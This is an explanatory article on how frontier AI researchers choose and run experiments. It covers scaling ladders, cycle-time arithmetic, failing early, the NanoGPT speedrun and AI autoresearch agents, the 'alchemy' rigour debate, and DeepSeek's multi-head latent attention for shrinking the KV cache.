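# How frontier AI researchers choose experiments: speed, problem choice, research taste and engineering

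## How a frontier model is improved, and what a researcher has to decide

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems of their day. Most are large language models, and they are built by a small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Researchers at these companies improve the models mainly by experiment. They change something about how a model learns, train a small version with the change, and check whether it is better than one trained without it. They have far more ideas than they can test, and most of the ideas fail. People inside the companies disagree about how to choose which ideas to test and what would make the whole process faster.

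### How training works

A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these numbers, starting with pre-training, in which the model predicts text. Software cuts a huge collection of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The average error, called the loss, is the mean of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69; at one quarter, the loss is about 1.39.

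Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs. An automatic check, a person or another model scores each attempt, and the algorithm then makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of output that scored well.

The main training run is the large, expensive run that produces the model a company will release. Before and during it, researchers do many smaller runs to test ideas. Experiment compute, the computing power used for these tests, competes for chips with the main training runs and with serving users.

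### One idea on its way into a model

Suppose a researcher thinks of a new rule for updating a model's parameters during training. In a February 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two leaders of Google's work on its Gemini models, described what happens to such an idea next.

It starts with a small test. The researcher copies a simple code base, writes the new rule into it, and trains two small models on the same data, one with the new rule and one with the old. The model with the old rule is the baseline, and the other result can't be interpreted without it. Shazeer's dream is to wake up with an idea, code it in a day and have initial results in a day. Dean added that an experiment at this size might take an hour or two to run, while a bigger one takes two weeks. The cycle time is the time from having an idea to having an interpreted result that shapes the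 next experiment.

Researchers drop most ideas after the first small experiment. Shazeer said that an idea that seems certain to work has a 2% chance of working, and only if the researcher is brilliant. The figure is a quip rather than a statistic, but Dean also said that researchers never try combining most ideas with anything else, because the first experiment was disappointing. When so few ideas work, only small tests are practical. Testing a thousand ideas at a thousandth of the full computing power uses as much of it as testing one at full scale. Shazeer complained that everyone seems to want to run at maximum scale anyway.

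If the new rule beats the baseline, it goes up the scaling ladder, a series of test runs of growing size in which an idea must keep helping at each step. Researchers get more out of the ladder by fitting a scaling law, a curve that predicts a model's error from its size, data or computing power. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, describe the purpose plainly: to compare training methods, datasets and model designs cheaply, by extrapolating from models that are easier to train. DeepMind researchers used a well-known form of the curve in 2022 for their Chinchilla model:

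L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and the dataset became. The researcher estimates the other constants from the small runs. The Chinchilla team found an α of about 0.34, which means that doubling the number of parameters shrinks the middle term by about a fifth. The next doubling removes about a fifth of what is left, so each gain is smaller than the last and takes more compute. To judge the new update rule, the researcher fits one curve to the runs with the old rule and another to those with the new one, extends both to the size of the main training run, and compares the losses they predict.

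Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), many of them at the Allen Institute for AI, published a ladder of small models for predicting how well larger ones would perform. Training the small models took about 1% of the computing power used for the larger ones, which had 7 and 13 billion parameters. The standard curves for loss don't accurately predict a model's score on a particular task, so the researchers used model size and the amount of training data to predict the loss on that task, then used that loss to predict the score.

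The method is best supported in pre-training. The essay *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (August 2026) points out that clear scaling laws exist only for the relation between model size, the amount of data from one fixed mixture, and the loss on that same mixture. People in the industry also talk of "scaling" reinforcement learning, or the computing power a model uses while answering. More computing power does help there, but a researcher with an idea about reinforcement learning has a less clear scaling law to extrapolate from.

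Suppose that the new rule helps at the first two sizes and stops helping at the third. The rule may work only in small models, but something else could also be the cause. Shazeer mentioned number formats that are a little too coarse somewhere in the system, or a problem in the data; Dean mentioned a single faulty machine that corrupts the calculations. Any of these makes the model only slightly worse, so nobody gets an error message. Neural networks tolerate mistakes so well that code with a bug in it will usually still train, and occasionally the bug turns out to be an improvement. The researcher has to guess at a cause and design a test that would separate it from the others, for instance by repeating the third run and its baseline with a finer number format. If the gain comes back, the number format was the problem and the rule still works at that size. The researcher also has to decide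 when to stop looking for other causes, because stopping too early can mean discarding a good idea, and continuing too long can use up weeks of experiment compute on a bad one.

Ideas that work on their own must then work together. Shazeer said that improvements fail to stack about half the time. Dean gave the example of a new way of updating the parameters, which might interact badly with a new way of handling video. Each addition also makes the system more complex, which slows it down and adds risk, but each researcher wants their own invention included. The changes that pass become part of the recipe for the main training run. Shazeer calls experiments at that size "N = 1". The company does the run once, with no baseline to compare it with, and if something looks wrong, a group of very good people try to work out why.

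### Where the choices fall

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 report on how the company's researchers work, describes a similar loop, from designing improvements to integrating the successful ones into "a core training run". A failure at any step can hold up the rest. OpenAI sorts the work using a list of six phases that the research group Epoch AI published in June 2026 in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*. Epoch AI modelled the list on O\*NET, the database economists use to break American jobs down into tasks, and filled the six phases with more than sixty tasks. It decided against sorting them by stage of training, partly because a task like writing experiment code would appear in every stage, and partly because real training is much messier than pre-training followed by something else.

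| Phase | Work in it | A choice about the new update rule |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Test this idea or another one; persist after a failure or stop |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Which model sizes, which baseline, what result would count as success |
| Build | Code and datasets | A quick hack, or code that colleagues can use too |
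| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving | Let a run that looks unhealthy finish, or kill it |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Whether the gain is real, and what caused the failure |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Whether to press for a place in the main training run |

Every row involves some choice, but the choices that can waste a month are mostly in the rows for deciding, designing and analysing. They take up a smaller share of the working day than their importance suggests. For *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI interviewed eight researchers and engineers. He found that high-level planning takes relatively little dedicated time but is crucial to a project's success, and that analysing results requires deep reasoning in situations nobody has met before.

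By 2026, AI agents had taken on much of the building and some of the running. These systems carry out a task over many steps by writing code, running it and reading the results. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by phase and found that their work grew in every category between January and August, while high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total. This is a crude measure of who makes the decisions, because it counts tokens, and a decision to drop a project takes few words whoever makes it. But OpenAI also states that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

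### Ideas are cheap and information is poor

The March 2024 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken* contains a candid description of that judgement. Douglas was then working on Gemini at Google and had been in the field for about a year and a half. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, introduced him by quoting another researcher, Noam Brown, who ranked him among the most important people behind Gemini's success. Bricken, who came from neuroscience, worked at Anthropic on interpretability, the attempt to find out what goes on inside a trained model. Both were friends of Patel's, and the conversation is informal and fast-moving. Douglas warned that he had worked mainly on inference, which means running a finished model efficiently, and only partly on pre-training research.

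When Patel asked how an idea becomes a better model, Douglas said the core of the work is a cycle of coming up with an idea, testing it at different scales, and working out what went wrong. He thought most people would be surprised by how much effort the last step takes. Ideas are comparatively easy to come up with, he said, and many researchers keep long lists of them. He found it much harder to narrow the list, which he described as "shot calling, under very imperfect information".

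Douglas explained that a researcher looking at early runs sees a few points with a curve through them and never knows whether the trend will hold, since some changes that help small models hurt large ones. Patel suggested that behind every smooth curve in a published report are many runs that went flat, and Douglas agreed. Researchers have informal theories about why certain things work, but they have to keep guessing why runs failed and which experiment would confirm the guess.

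This is also why a company cannot use all its chips for small tests. Douglas said every pre-training team has to divide its computing power between research and scaling up its best recipe so far. A team that goes too long without a big run may accumulate improvements that look efficient but lead it away from anything that works at full size.

### What outsiders can find out

Much of the evidence on how researchers choose experiments consists of accounts like these, which depend on who gives them. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) draws on interviews with five current or former employees of leading companies, whom the interviewers found through their professional networks. The interviewers say that this sample leans towards people who expect fast progress. Essays by researchers have the same weakness, since each gives only one person's view.

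The advantage of open experiments is that anyone can check them. Choshen and colleagues, for example, released the losses and test scores of 485 published models. But Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* describes two obstacles to studying AI research from outside: the most important work happens inside companies, where outsiders can't see it well, and imitating it at a realistic scale takes more chips than most outsiders can pay for.

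The companies have begun to publish their own figures. OpenAI reported that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but noted that its computing power had also grown a great deal, so the record can't be credited to agents alone. Its "researchers" include managers and people who build infrastructure. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), covers how researchers divide their time as well as how many experiments they run. Outsiders still mostly don't know which ideas a company tried and dropped, how many of those were good, or how often its scaling ladder gave misleading results.

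### What limits progress?

In about twenty minutes of the 2024 conversation, Douglas and Bricken between them supported five different answers. The first is speed of iteration, because the best researchers Douglas had seen could all try experiments very fast, and "cycle time separates people". The second is problem choice, because Douglas thought a lot of good research comes from working backwards from the problems that most need solving. The third is research taste, meaning judgement about what to try and what to conclude where no rule gives the answer. Taste would be the limit if everyone already has good ideas on their list but few people can tell which ones they are. The fourth is engineering, which would be the limit if research is held up by a shortage of people who can build the experiments and make the underlying systems run well. Bricken said his own team was short of such people.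 The last is computing power, and Douglas guessed that ten times as much would make the Gemini programme perhaps five times faster.

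## The case for speed: running many small experiments quickly

The argument for speed is that most ideas fail and nobody can reliably tell in advance which ones will, so a researcher who tests more ideas in a year finds more that work. Douglas's remark to Patel that cycle time sets researchers apart reflects this view. Bricken supports it with his view that machine learning is so empirical that the field is in effect running an evolutionary search over possible designs, and doing no better than evolution would. Evolution improves designs only over successive generations, so if Bricken is even roughly right, the time each round of experiments takes matters a great deal.

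Douglas's example was Alec Radford, lead author of the 2018 paper that introduced OpenAI's first GPT model. Douglas had heard that Radford works mostly in a Jupyter notebook, a document in which a programmer runs a few lines of code at a time and sees each result immediately, and that someone else then turns his code into production systems. The story is second-hand, and this arrangement may be a result of Radford's success rather than a cause of it, since a company will more readily lend an engineer to someone whose ideas already tend to work. But it illustrates the arrangement that advocates of speed recommend, in which the person with the ideas doesn't spend time making code robust before an idea has passed its first tests.

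### What makes a cycle long

Douglas thought someone working alone would iterate much faster, because a code base that supports many researchers becomes complex. Trying a new update rule in a notebook may mean rewriting one function, but in shared code the rule also has to work with how the company splits a model across many chips, without breaking anything colleagues are running.

The experiment then has to wait for chips. Douglas said that most of the companies always had more experiments than computing power to run them, so even a two-hour test can spend a day in a queue. Researchers fill the gap by starting other projects. This produces more results per month, but it doesn't shorten the cycle for any one idea and may lengthen it, because the researcher is thinking about something else when the result arrives. Researchers then have to work out why a run failed, which Douglas called probably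 the most complex part.

These delays add up, so removing one has a limited effect. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Suppose a five-day cycle consists of one day writing code, two days waiting and running, and two days working out what happened. Writing the code eight times as fast would still leave a cycle of more than four days. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, similarly said that a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make that person 100 times as productive, because other bottlenecks remain.

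### Sixty tries against twelve

A shorter experiment cycle gives a researcher more chances to find something that works. In 60 working days, a researcher with a one-day cycle gets 60 tries, while one with a five-day cycle gets 12. If each try independently has a chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 5%, the faster researcher has a 95% chance of at least one success, and the slower one has a 46% chance.

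Better judgement could make up some of the difference. If the slow researcher picks ideas that each have a 10% chance of working, the odds rise to 72%, still well short of 95%. To match the fast researcher, the slow one would need a hit rate of about 23%, four and a half times the fast one's.

The comparison assumes that a one-day try is as good as a five-day try. It may not be, since some ideas don't fit into a day. But the fast researcher has a lot of room here: even if a one-day try has only a 1% chance of working, 60 of them give 45%, about the same as 12 tries at 5%. (A success in a small test can also be a false positive, and more tries produce more of those.)

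The formula also assumes that tries are independent, which they usually aren't. Sixty variations on one approach may all fail for the same reason. Suppose that half of all approaches would fail however they were implemented, and that each try at a workable approach has a 10% chance of success. The average is still 5% per try. But a fast researcher who spends all 60 days on one approach now succeeds only 50% of the time, against 36% for the slow one, so most of the advantage of speed is gone.

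The advantage of speed returns if the researcher pays attention to the failures. After 12 failures in a row, the researcher can be 78% sure that the approach is hopeless. The slow researcher reaches that point on day 60, while the fast one reaches it on day 12 and has time to try four more approaches.

| Assumption | One-day cycle, 60 tries | Five-day cycle, 12 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tries, 5% each | 95% | 46% |
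| Independent tries, 10% each | 99.8% | 72% |
| A single approach, which may be hopeless | 50% | 36% |
| A new approach after every 12 failures (fast) or 6 failures (slow) | 89% | 41% |

The last row overstates both researchers' results because it leaves out the time it takes to set up a new approach. That setup time is why people stay with the old one.

Failures can also teach a researcher to choose better experiments within an approach. Suppose each try, whatever its result, raises the hit rate of the next by half a percentage point. Without learning, the fast researcher expects 3 successes in 60 days and the slow one 0.6, a ratio of five to one. With learning, they expect about 11.9 and 0.9, a ratio of nearly thirteen to one. The expected number of successes is *np* + *rn*(*n* − 1)/2, where *n* is the number of tries, *p* is the initial hit rate and *r* is the gain per try. The second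 term grows roughly with the square of the number of tries. The half point is invented, and no hit rate could rise like that for long, but any learning of this kind favours the researcher who makes more tries.

Cycle time matters separately from the number of experiments because each result can inform the next experiment. Sixty runs launched together on sixty sets of chips produce as many results as sixty runs in sequence, and sooner, but none of them can be designed using the others' results. A researcher who launches runs faster than they can interpret the results has the same problem.

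### Failing early

In his essay *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, describes a method for learning from failure sooner. He writes that he made little progress for over a year before adopting it and then finished a project every four months on average, although other changes also helped.

A project usually has several parts, all of which must work. Steinhardt starts with whichever gives the most information per unit of time, usually something quick that might well fail. He used to do the easy parts first, but then he would hit a fundamental obstacle in the hard part and have to scrap the whole plan, including most of the work on the easy parts. The hardest part isn't always the best place to start either, because a task can be hard just because it is long and fiddly, with little risk of failure.

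In one of his examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time, and a hard task takes four hours and succeeds 40% of the time. If the easy task is done first, there is a 10% chance that it fails and makes the hard one unnecessary, which saves 24 minutes on average. If the hard task is done first, there is a 60% chance that it fails and saves the 30 minutes for the easy one, an average of 18 minutes. So the easy task should come first. If the hard task took only two hours, doing the easy task first would save just 12 minutes on average, and the hard task should come first.

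That calculation becomes impractical with many tasks because it has to compare every possible order. Steinhardt instead ranks tasks by their failure rate, ln(1/*p*)/*T*, where *p* is the chance of success and *T* is the time the task takes. In the example, the rates are 0.0035 per minute for the easy task and 0.0038 for the hard one, so the hard task now narrowly comes first. The answers differ because the failure-rate method assumes that failure can show up at any moment, while the first method assumes that it shows up only at the end. Steinhardt admits that nobody can estimate such probabilities well and that he sorts tasks into rough groups. But many real cases aren't close. For example, a two-hour task with a 65% chance of success has almost 25 times the failure rate of a twelve-hour task with a 90% chance.

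Steinhardt estimates that sorting tasks this way should improve efficiency by a factor of two or three. He expects a larger gain from "de-risking", which means quickly checking whether a task is feasible before doing it. Someone planning to build a large dataset and train a model on it can first download a few thousand examples and read some of them. Someone building a system from several components can replace one with a fake version, such as one that looks up the right answers, to see how well the whole system could work. If the system performs badly even with the fake component, there's no point in building the real one.

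When an experiment fails, Steinhardt tries to find out why. The failure alone rules out one implementation of an idea, perhaps 0.1% of the possible ones, but understanding the cause can rule out a whole family of them. He once spent months trying approaches that all failed for the same reason, though he had enough data to see this after a couple of weeks. The third row of the table describes his situation.

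*Hyperband*, a method for choosing training settings, automates failing early by starting many runs and stopping the weaker ones after a few steps. This works when the settings that would end up best are usually in the top half early on. A well-known exception is a run with a small learning rate, meaning that each update changes the parameters only a little. Such a run looks worse at first but may finish ahead, so a researcher who stops every slow starter will keep discarding runs of this kind.

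AI agents also run small tests before committing to a training run, though it isn't clear that they gain from it. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes agents that tried out a new update rule on made-up gradients (the values a training algorithm uses to adjust each parameter) before launching a training run. DeepSeek V4 Pro ran about six times as many of these side experiments per training run in the Prime Agent harness (the software that gives a model its tools) as in Claude Code. But the difference in final results between the harnesses was small compared with the noise.

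### Speedruns and autoresearch

The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest created by the researcher Keller Jordan, is a public example of rapid iteration. Contestants try to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 as fast as they can on eight Nvidia H100 chips. In 2024 this took 45 minutes. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, contestants cut the time to 3 minutes by January 2025, stayed near there until July, and then reached 2 minutes 20 seconds within three months. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to about 1 minute 26 seconds, roughly 31 times faster than at the start. Each record also shortens the next contestant's experiments.

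The contest's most important result is Muon, a new update rule that set the third record. Muon came from short runs on a small model, so its later use in Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, is good evidence for the speed view. Many of the other records came from simpler work, such as switching to a newly released software library, which made training 30% faster.

The list of records can't show how many ideas failed, since contestants only submit what worked. A project called autoresearch gives a better idea of that. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released it in March 2026. A person writes a file of instructions about what to explore, and then, as adlrocha, in *Auto-research*, describes, an agent does the rest:

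1. It edits the code that trains a small language model.
2. It trains the model for exactly five minutes.
3. It measures the error on text that the model hasn't trained on.
4. It keeps the change if the error has fallen, reverts it if not, and starts again.

That makes about twelve experiments an hour. The measure is bits per byte, which is the loss converted into the number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of text. Garry's List points out that this measure doesn't depend on how text is split into tokens, so the agent can change the model's vocabulary or design and still get a fair comparison. Because every run lasts five minutes, changes that speed up training also improve the result by fitting in more steps, and the best settings depend on the machine.

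VentureBeat reported that the agent ran 126 experiments in a single night. In a longer run, according to Fortune (2026), it ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. That is a success rate of just under 3%, close to the 2% in Shazeer's quip. At that rate, a person who tried 12 experiments would have a 29% chance of finding at least one helpful change. Karpathy then applied all 20 changes to a larger, though still small, model, and the time it took to match OpenAI's old GPT-2 model fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

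Much of this may be tuning rather than invention. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) compared nine search methods on Karpathy's task, giving each three 24-hour runs. The best of the older algorithms, which choose settings statistically without understanding the code, found a similarly good configuration about four times faster than the agent that edits code.

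Agents can use results to plan their next experiments, as well as to decide whether to keep a change. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), they use the measurements from earlier runs, including crashes, to revise their next proposals. Each agent specialises in one part of the training recipe and can see what the others have found. The system improved all three recipes it started from.

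The clearest evidence that success depends on more than the number of tries comes from the company Prime Intellect, which ran agents on another track of the speedrun. Participants in this track can change only the update rule and related settings, and they aim to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 18 models by how much of the gap they closed between a baseline of 3,290 steps and the human record of 2,600.

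| Model | Experiments | Best result (steps) | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 811 | 2,726 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 292 | 2,920 | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 963 | 3,042 | 35.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 489 | 3,232 | 8.4% |

Per experiment, Opus 5 improved by about eleven times as many steps as Muse Spark 1.1. The models used different harnesses and ran for different lengths of time, so the exact ratio doesn't mean much, but differences in the number of tries can't explain a gap that large. More tries did help individual models. Fable 5 improved from 3,010 steps after one day to 2,726 after just under nine, but Muse Spark 1.1 improved by only 8 steps between the end of its first day and the end of its 3.7-day run. So speed helps a researcher, human or AI, much more if they already choose experiments well.

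### The objection from rigour

Researchers were arguing about the drawbacks of trial and error well before agents began running experiments. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google said in an award speech at NIPS, the field's leading conference, that "machine learning has become alchemy", as Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reported. He complained that researchers kept trying things until something worked and often couldn't explain why it had.

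In *Winner's Curse?* (2018), D. Sculley, Rahimi and colleagues argued that the field's experimental standards hadn't kept up with its pace, and gave examples where this had slowed progress. The title refers to how the best of many noisy results is usually partly lucky, which can mislead a field. In 2017, for example, researchers tuned several language model designs equally thoroughly and found that the LSTM, an old design, beat newer ones that had seemed to improve on it. Anyone who had built on the newer designs for their supposed advantage had lost time. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Steinhardt likewise criticised papers that credit a new idea with gains that came from tuning. Steinhardt evidently saw no conflict between failing early and experimenting carefully.

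Yann LeCun, then Facebook's head of AI research, answered Rahimi within days in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the charge insulting and wrong. He wrote that inventions have nearly always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous. For over ten years, researchers had neglected neural networks, even though they worked in practice, because nobody could prove that they would train reliably. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

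LeCun was right about the history. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods "speed us up". He asked for simple experiments that would let newcomers learn what the experts know, and he wasn't asking anyone to wait for a theory. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), he and Benjamin Recht, his co-author on the talk, wrote that by rigour they mainly meant better experiments and that they didn't want the field to slow down. They also corrected one of the talk's examples, a baffling training failure that had turned out to be an ordinary bug. The software had rounded a setting of 0.999 up to 1, and the program then divided by zero. A colleague had found the cause through the kind of investigation they were asking for.

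Put this way, the objection is compatible with short cycles. A simple experiment that isolates one cause is often quick, and it provides the information Steinhardt's method is meant to find. The remaining disagreement is about how much time to spend explaining a change that already works. LeCun's history suggests using the change first and explaining it later, while the LSTM result shows that researchers can be wrong about whether a change works.

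Measurement has improved a lot since then, partly thanks to scaling laws. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls pre-training loss an excellent research tool and notes that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. The speedrun's optimizer track addresses some of the complaints about luck by counting a record only if it holds on average over eight runs with different random starting points. Such checks matter when gains are tiny. In *AutoScientists* (2026), a team of nine agents working on Karpathy's task accepted seven changes, one of which improved the score by just 0.00042 bits per byte, from about 0.98. The agents repeated that run with a second random starting point before accepting the change.

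Researchers have made less progress in explaining why things work, and in 2024 Douglas still described them as guessing. In the main speedrun, the compiled code ignored one setting for months. Contestants kept breaking records without noticing the bug, which an AI system eventually found.

The agents in Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) had some of the habits that Rahimi complained about. Over two weeks, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code did about 10,000 runs on the optimizer track, using some 14,000 chip-hours, and Claude reached 2,930 steps, compared with a human baseline of 2,990. But the agents didn't always retune basic settings such as the learning rate before testing a new update rule, so they dropped some promising ideas too soon. Codex sometimes stopped runs before the learning rate had finished coming down, which is the mistake described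 in Hyperband's exception. Both agents also kept adding components, and only about 5% of the runs removed any to see whether they mattered. In Claude's last session, a thorough round of removals, with some retuning, improved the record by about 20 steps because some components had been making the result worse.

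## Starting from the problem or from the idea

Researchers disagree about where good experiments come from. Some start from a known fault in the model, work backwards to possible fixes, and drop any that don't help. Others start from an idea that interests them and keep working on it, even if it has no obvious use yet or the first results go against it.

### Working backwards from a fault

In the 2024 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Douglas said that researchers can name a couple of "grand problems" in making models better, and that they find more faults each time they train at a larger scale. Much of the research agenda for the next model comes from these faults. Bricken said his interpretability team had more ideas than it could test and had to prioritise ruthlessly. Douglas thought ruthless prioritisation separated a lot of good research from research that doesn't succeed.

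Douglas's reason was that so much of the field's early theory has broken down that researchers can't rely on it, and should instead prefer simple explanations and look directly at what is going wrong. He said the most effective people don't get too attached to a solution they already know. Newcomers from another academic field often try to solve everything with that field's methods. The best researchers take ideas from both reinforcement learning and optimisation theory, and understand computer systems well enough to know what limits a solution.

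Douglas was frustrated by research on attention, the part of a language model that lets each token draw on the tokens before it. When a model reads *n* tokens, the number of comparisons between them grows with *n*², so many researchers have looked for forms of attention that avoid this quadratic growth. Douglas pointed out that in a typical model, the rest of the network uses more computation than attention until the text is quite long. In a standard design, each layer does about 4*nd* operations per token for attention and 24*d*² for everything else, where *d* is the length of the list of numbers that represents a token. Attention uses more only beyond 6*d* tokens, which is about 49,000 tokens if *d* is 8,192. And when the model is writing, it compares each new token with the earlier text once, so the computation per token grows only in proportion to the text's length. Douglas still thought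 alternatives to attention were worth exploring, but he wanted people to first check which parts of the model used the most computation.

Schulman (2020) gives beginners similar advice in *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research*, recommending goal-driven over idea-driven research for most people. In idea-driven research, someone reads a paper on how to do something, thinks of a way to do it better, and tests it. In goal-driven research, someone picks a new capability they want to achieve, tries the existing methods, and then develops better ones. Researchers around the world read the same papers and get similar ideas, so an idea-driven project runs a high risk of duplicating someone else's work, whereas a specific goal leads to questions that nobody else is asking.

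As a doctoral student, Schulman wanted a simulated humanoid robot to learn to run. While he was working on this, DeepMind published a program that learned to play Atari games through Q-learning, which estimates how good each possible action is. Many researchers rushed to improve Q-learning, but Schulman had already explored it and decided it didn't suit his robot. He continued with policy gradients, which adjust the program's behaviour directly, and that work led to PPO, now one of his best-known methods. He also avoided building knowledge about walking into his algorithms, because a researcher who takes a goal too literally can reach it with a trick that is no use for anything else.

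The mathematician Richard Hamming, who spent thirty years at Bell Labs, thought most scientists chose their problems badly. He asked the chemists he ate lunch with what the important problems in their field were, and a week or so later he asked which of them they were working on. He then asked why they were at Bell Labs if their work wasn't important. In *You and Your Research*, Hamming (1986) counted a problem as important only if someone had a reasonable way to attack it. He therefore excluded time travel and antigravity, even though solving them would matter enormously.

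Hamming's version of working backwards involves a lot of waiting for ideas. He said that most great scientists keep 10 to 20 important problems in mind without knowing how to solve them. When an idea that bears on one of them turns up, they drop everything else and pursue it.

Miranda (2026), on a Stanford web page, applies a similar test to a single week's work, advising researchers to choose the biggest risk they can tackle that week. One example is why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. A researcher can study this by scoring existing models differently instead of training new ones. If an answer counts only when five tokens in a row are right, a model with a 50% chance on each token scores 3% and one with a 90% chance scores 59%, so steady improvement can look like a jump. If the jump disappears under a score that gives partial credit, the researcher has the main result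 within days.

### How DeepSeek cut the memory that long texts need

The Chinese company DeepSeek is a well-documented example of fitting a design to its constraints. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) explain how the company dealt with the memory its models need for long texts.

Each layer of a model has many attention units, called heads, that work in parallel. For every earlier token, a head needs two lists of numbers. It compares the first, the key, with a query from the newest token to decide how relevant the earlier token is. The second, the value, holds the information to pass on. Keys and values don't change once the model has calculated them, so the system stores them in what engineers call the KV cache. The cache takes up

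2 × *h* × *d* × *p* bytes per token in each layer,

where *h* is the number of heads, *d* is now the length of each key or value, and *p* is the number of bytes per number. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 heads, with lists of 128 numbers at two bytes each. With ordinary attention that would come to 65,536 bytes, as *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) calculates. Across the model's 61 layers, it is 4 megabytes for every token. A text of 100,000 tokens would need 400 gigabytes, five times the memory of one of the H800 chips that DeepSeek trained on.

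The cache also slows generation, because the chip has to read all of it for each new token. Zhao and colleagues explain that modern chips do the arithmetic so fast that they spend most of this step waiting for memory. So the problem to solve was the size of the cache in bytes, rather than the *n*² that had attracted so much research.

Other researchers had already found three ways to shrink the cache. Several heads can share one set of keys and values. The system can discard all but a window of recent tokens, but that harms reasoning over long texts. It can also store each number less precisely, which Zhao and colleagues say has little effect on quality.

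DeepSeek instead used multi-head latent attention, or MLA, which it had introduced in its previous model, V2. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) defines it as joint compression of the keys and values. In simplified form, with *x* as the numbers that represent a token in some layer:

*c* = *W*ₓ*x*, *k*ᵢ = *A*ᵢ*c*, *v*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ*c*

The matrix *W*ₓ compresses *x* into a list *c* of 512 numbers. Head *i* can compute its key *k*ᵢ and value *v*ᵢ from *c* with the matrices *A*ᵢ and *B*ᵢ. The cache needs to hold only *c* and 64 numbers that record the token's position, a total of 576 numbers, or 1,152 bytes. Training sets these matrices along with the rest of the model, so the model learns what to keep in *c*.

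The system doesn't have to rebuild the keys, because a head's comparison of its query *q* with a key, *q* · (*A*ᵢ*c*), equals (*A*ᵢᵀ*q*) · *c*. The system can transform the query once and then compare it directly with every stored *c*. The usual way of marking position would break this shortcut, because it rotates each key by an amount that depends on the token's position, so MLA stores position separately. With the shortcut, each comparison involves 576 numbers instead of 128, so the chip does more arithmetic but reads less memory.

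| What the cache holds | Bytes per token per layer | Cache for 100,000 tokens, 61 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and values for each of 128 heads | 65,536 | 400 GB |
| One set for each of 8 groups of heads | 4,096 | 25 GB |
| MLA's compressed list | 1,152 | 7 GB |
| One set for all heads | 512 | 3 GB |

MLA doesn't give the smallest cache, but *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that it performs better than ordinary attention, while models whose heads share keys and values perform worse. Raschka notes that MLA is more complicated to build and serve than sharing, but becomes more attractive when models and texts are large.

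Zhao and colleagues report a cache of 70 kilobytes per token for DeepSeek-V3, compared with 327 for Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 for LLaMA-3.1 405B, two models that share keys and values within groups of heads. Qwen and LLaMA both store 4,096 bytes per layer, about 3.6 times as much as DeepSeek-V3. The rest of the gap has nothing to do with MLA and comes from their larger number of layers, 80 in Qwen and 126 in LLaMA.

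### Where the idea for MLA came from

Douglas and Bricken, by then both at Anthropic, discussed DeepSeek's papers in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* (2025). Douglas said that DeepSeek's models seem "perfectly designed up to their constraints", and that a reader can see which constraint the researchers were thinking about at each step. In his account, they were first limited by how fast they could read memory, so they used MLA, which does more arithmetic to read less memory, because their H800 chips had arithmetic capacity to spare. Later they expected to have fewer such chips, so they developed NSA, which reads only selected parts of the cache. He admired how simple the solutions were, and thought many researchers fail by building complicated things without thinking hard enough about the hardware.

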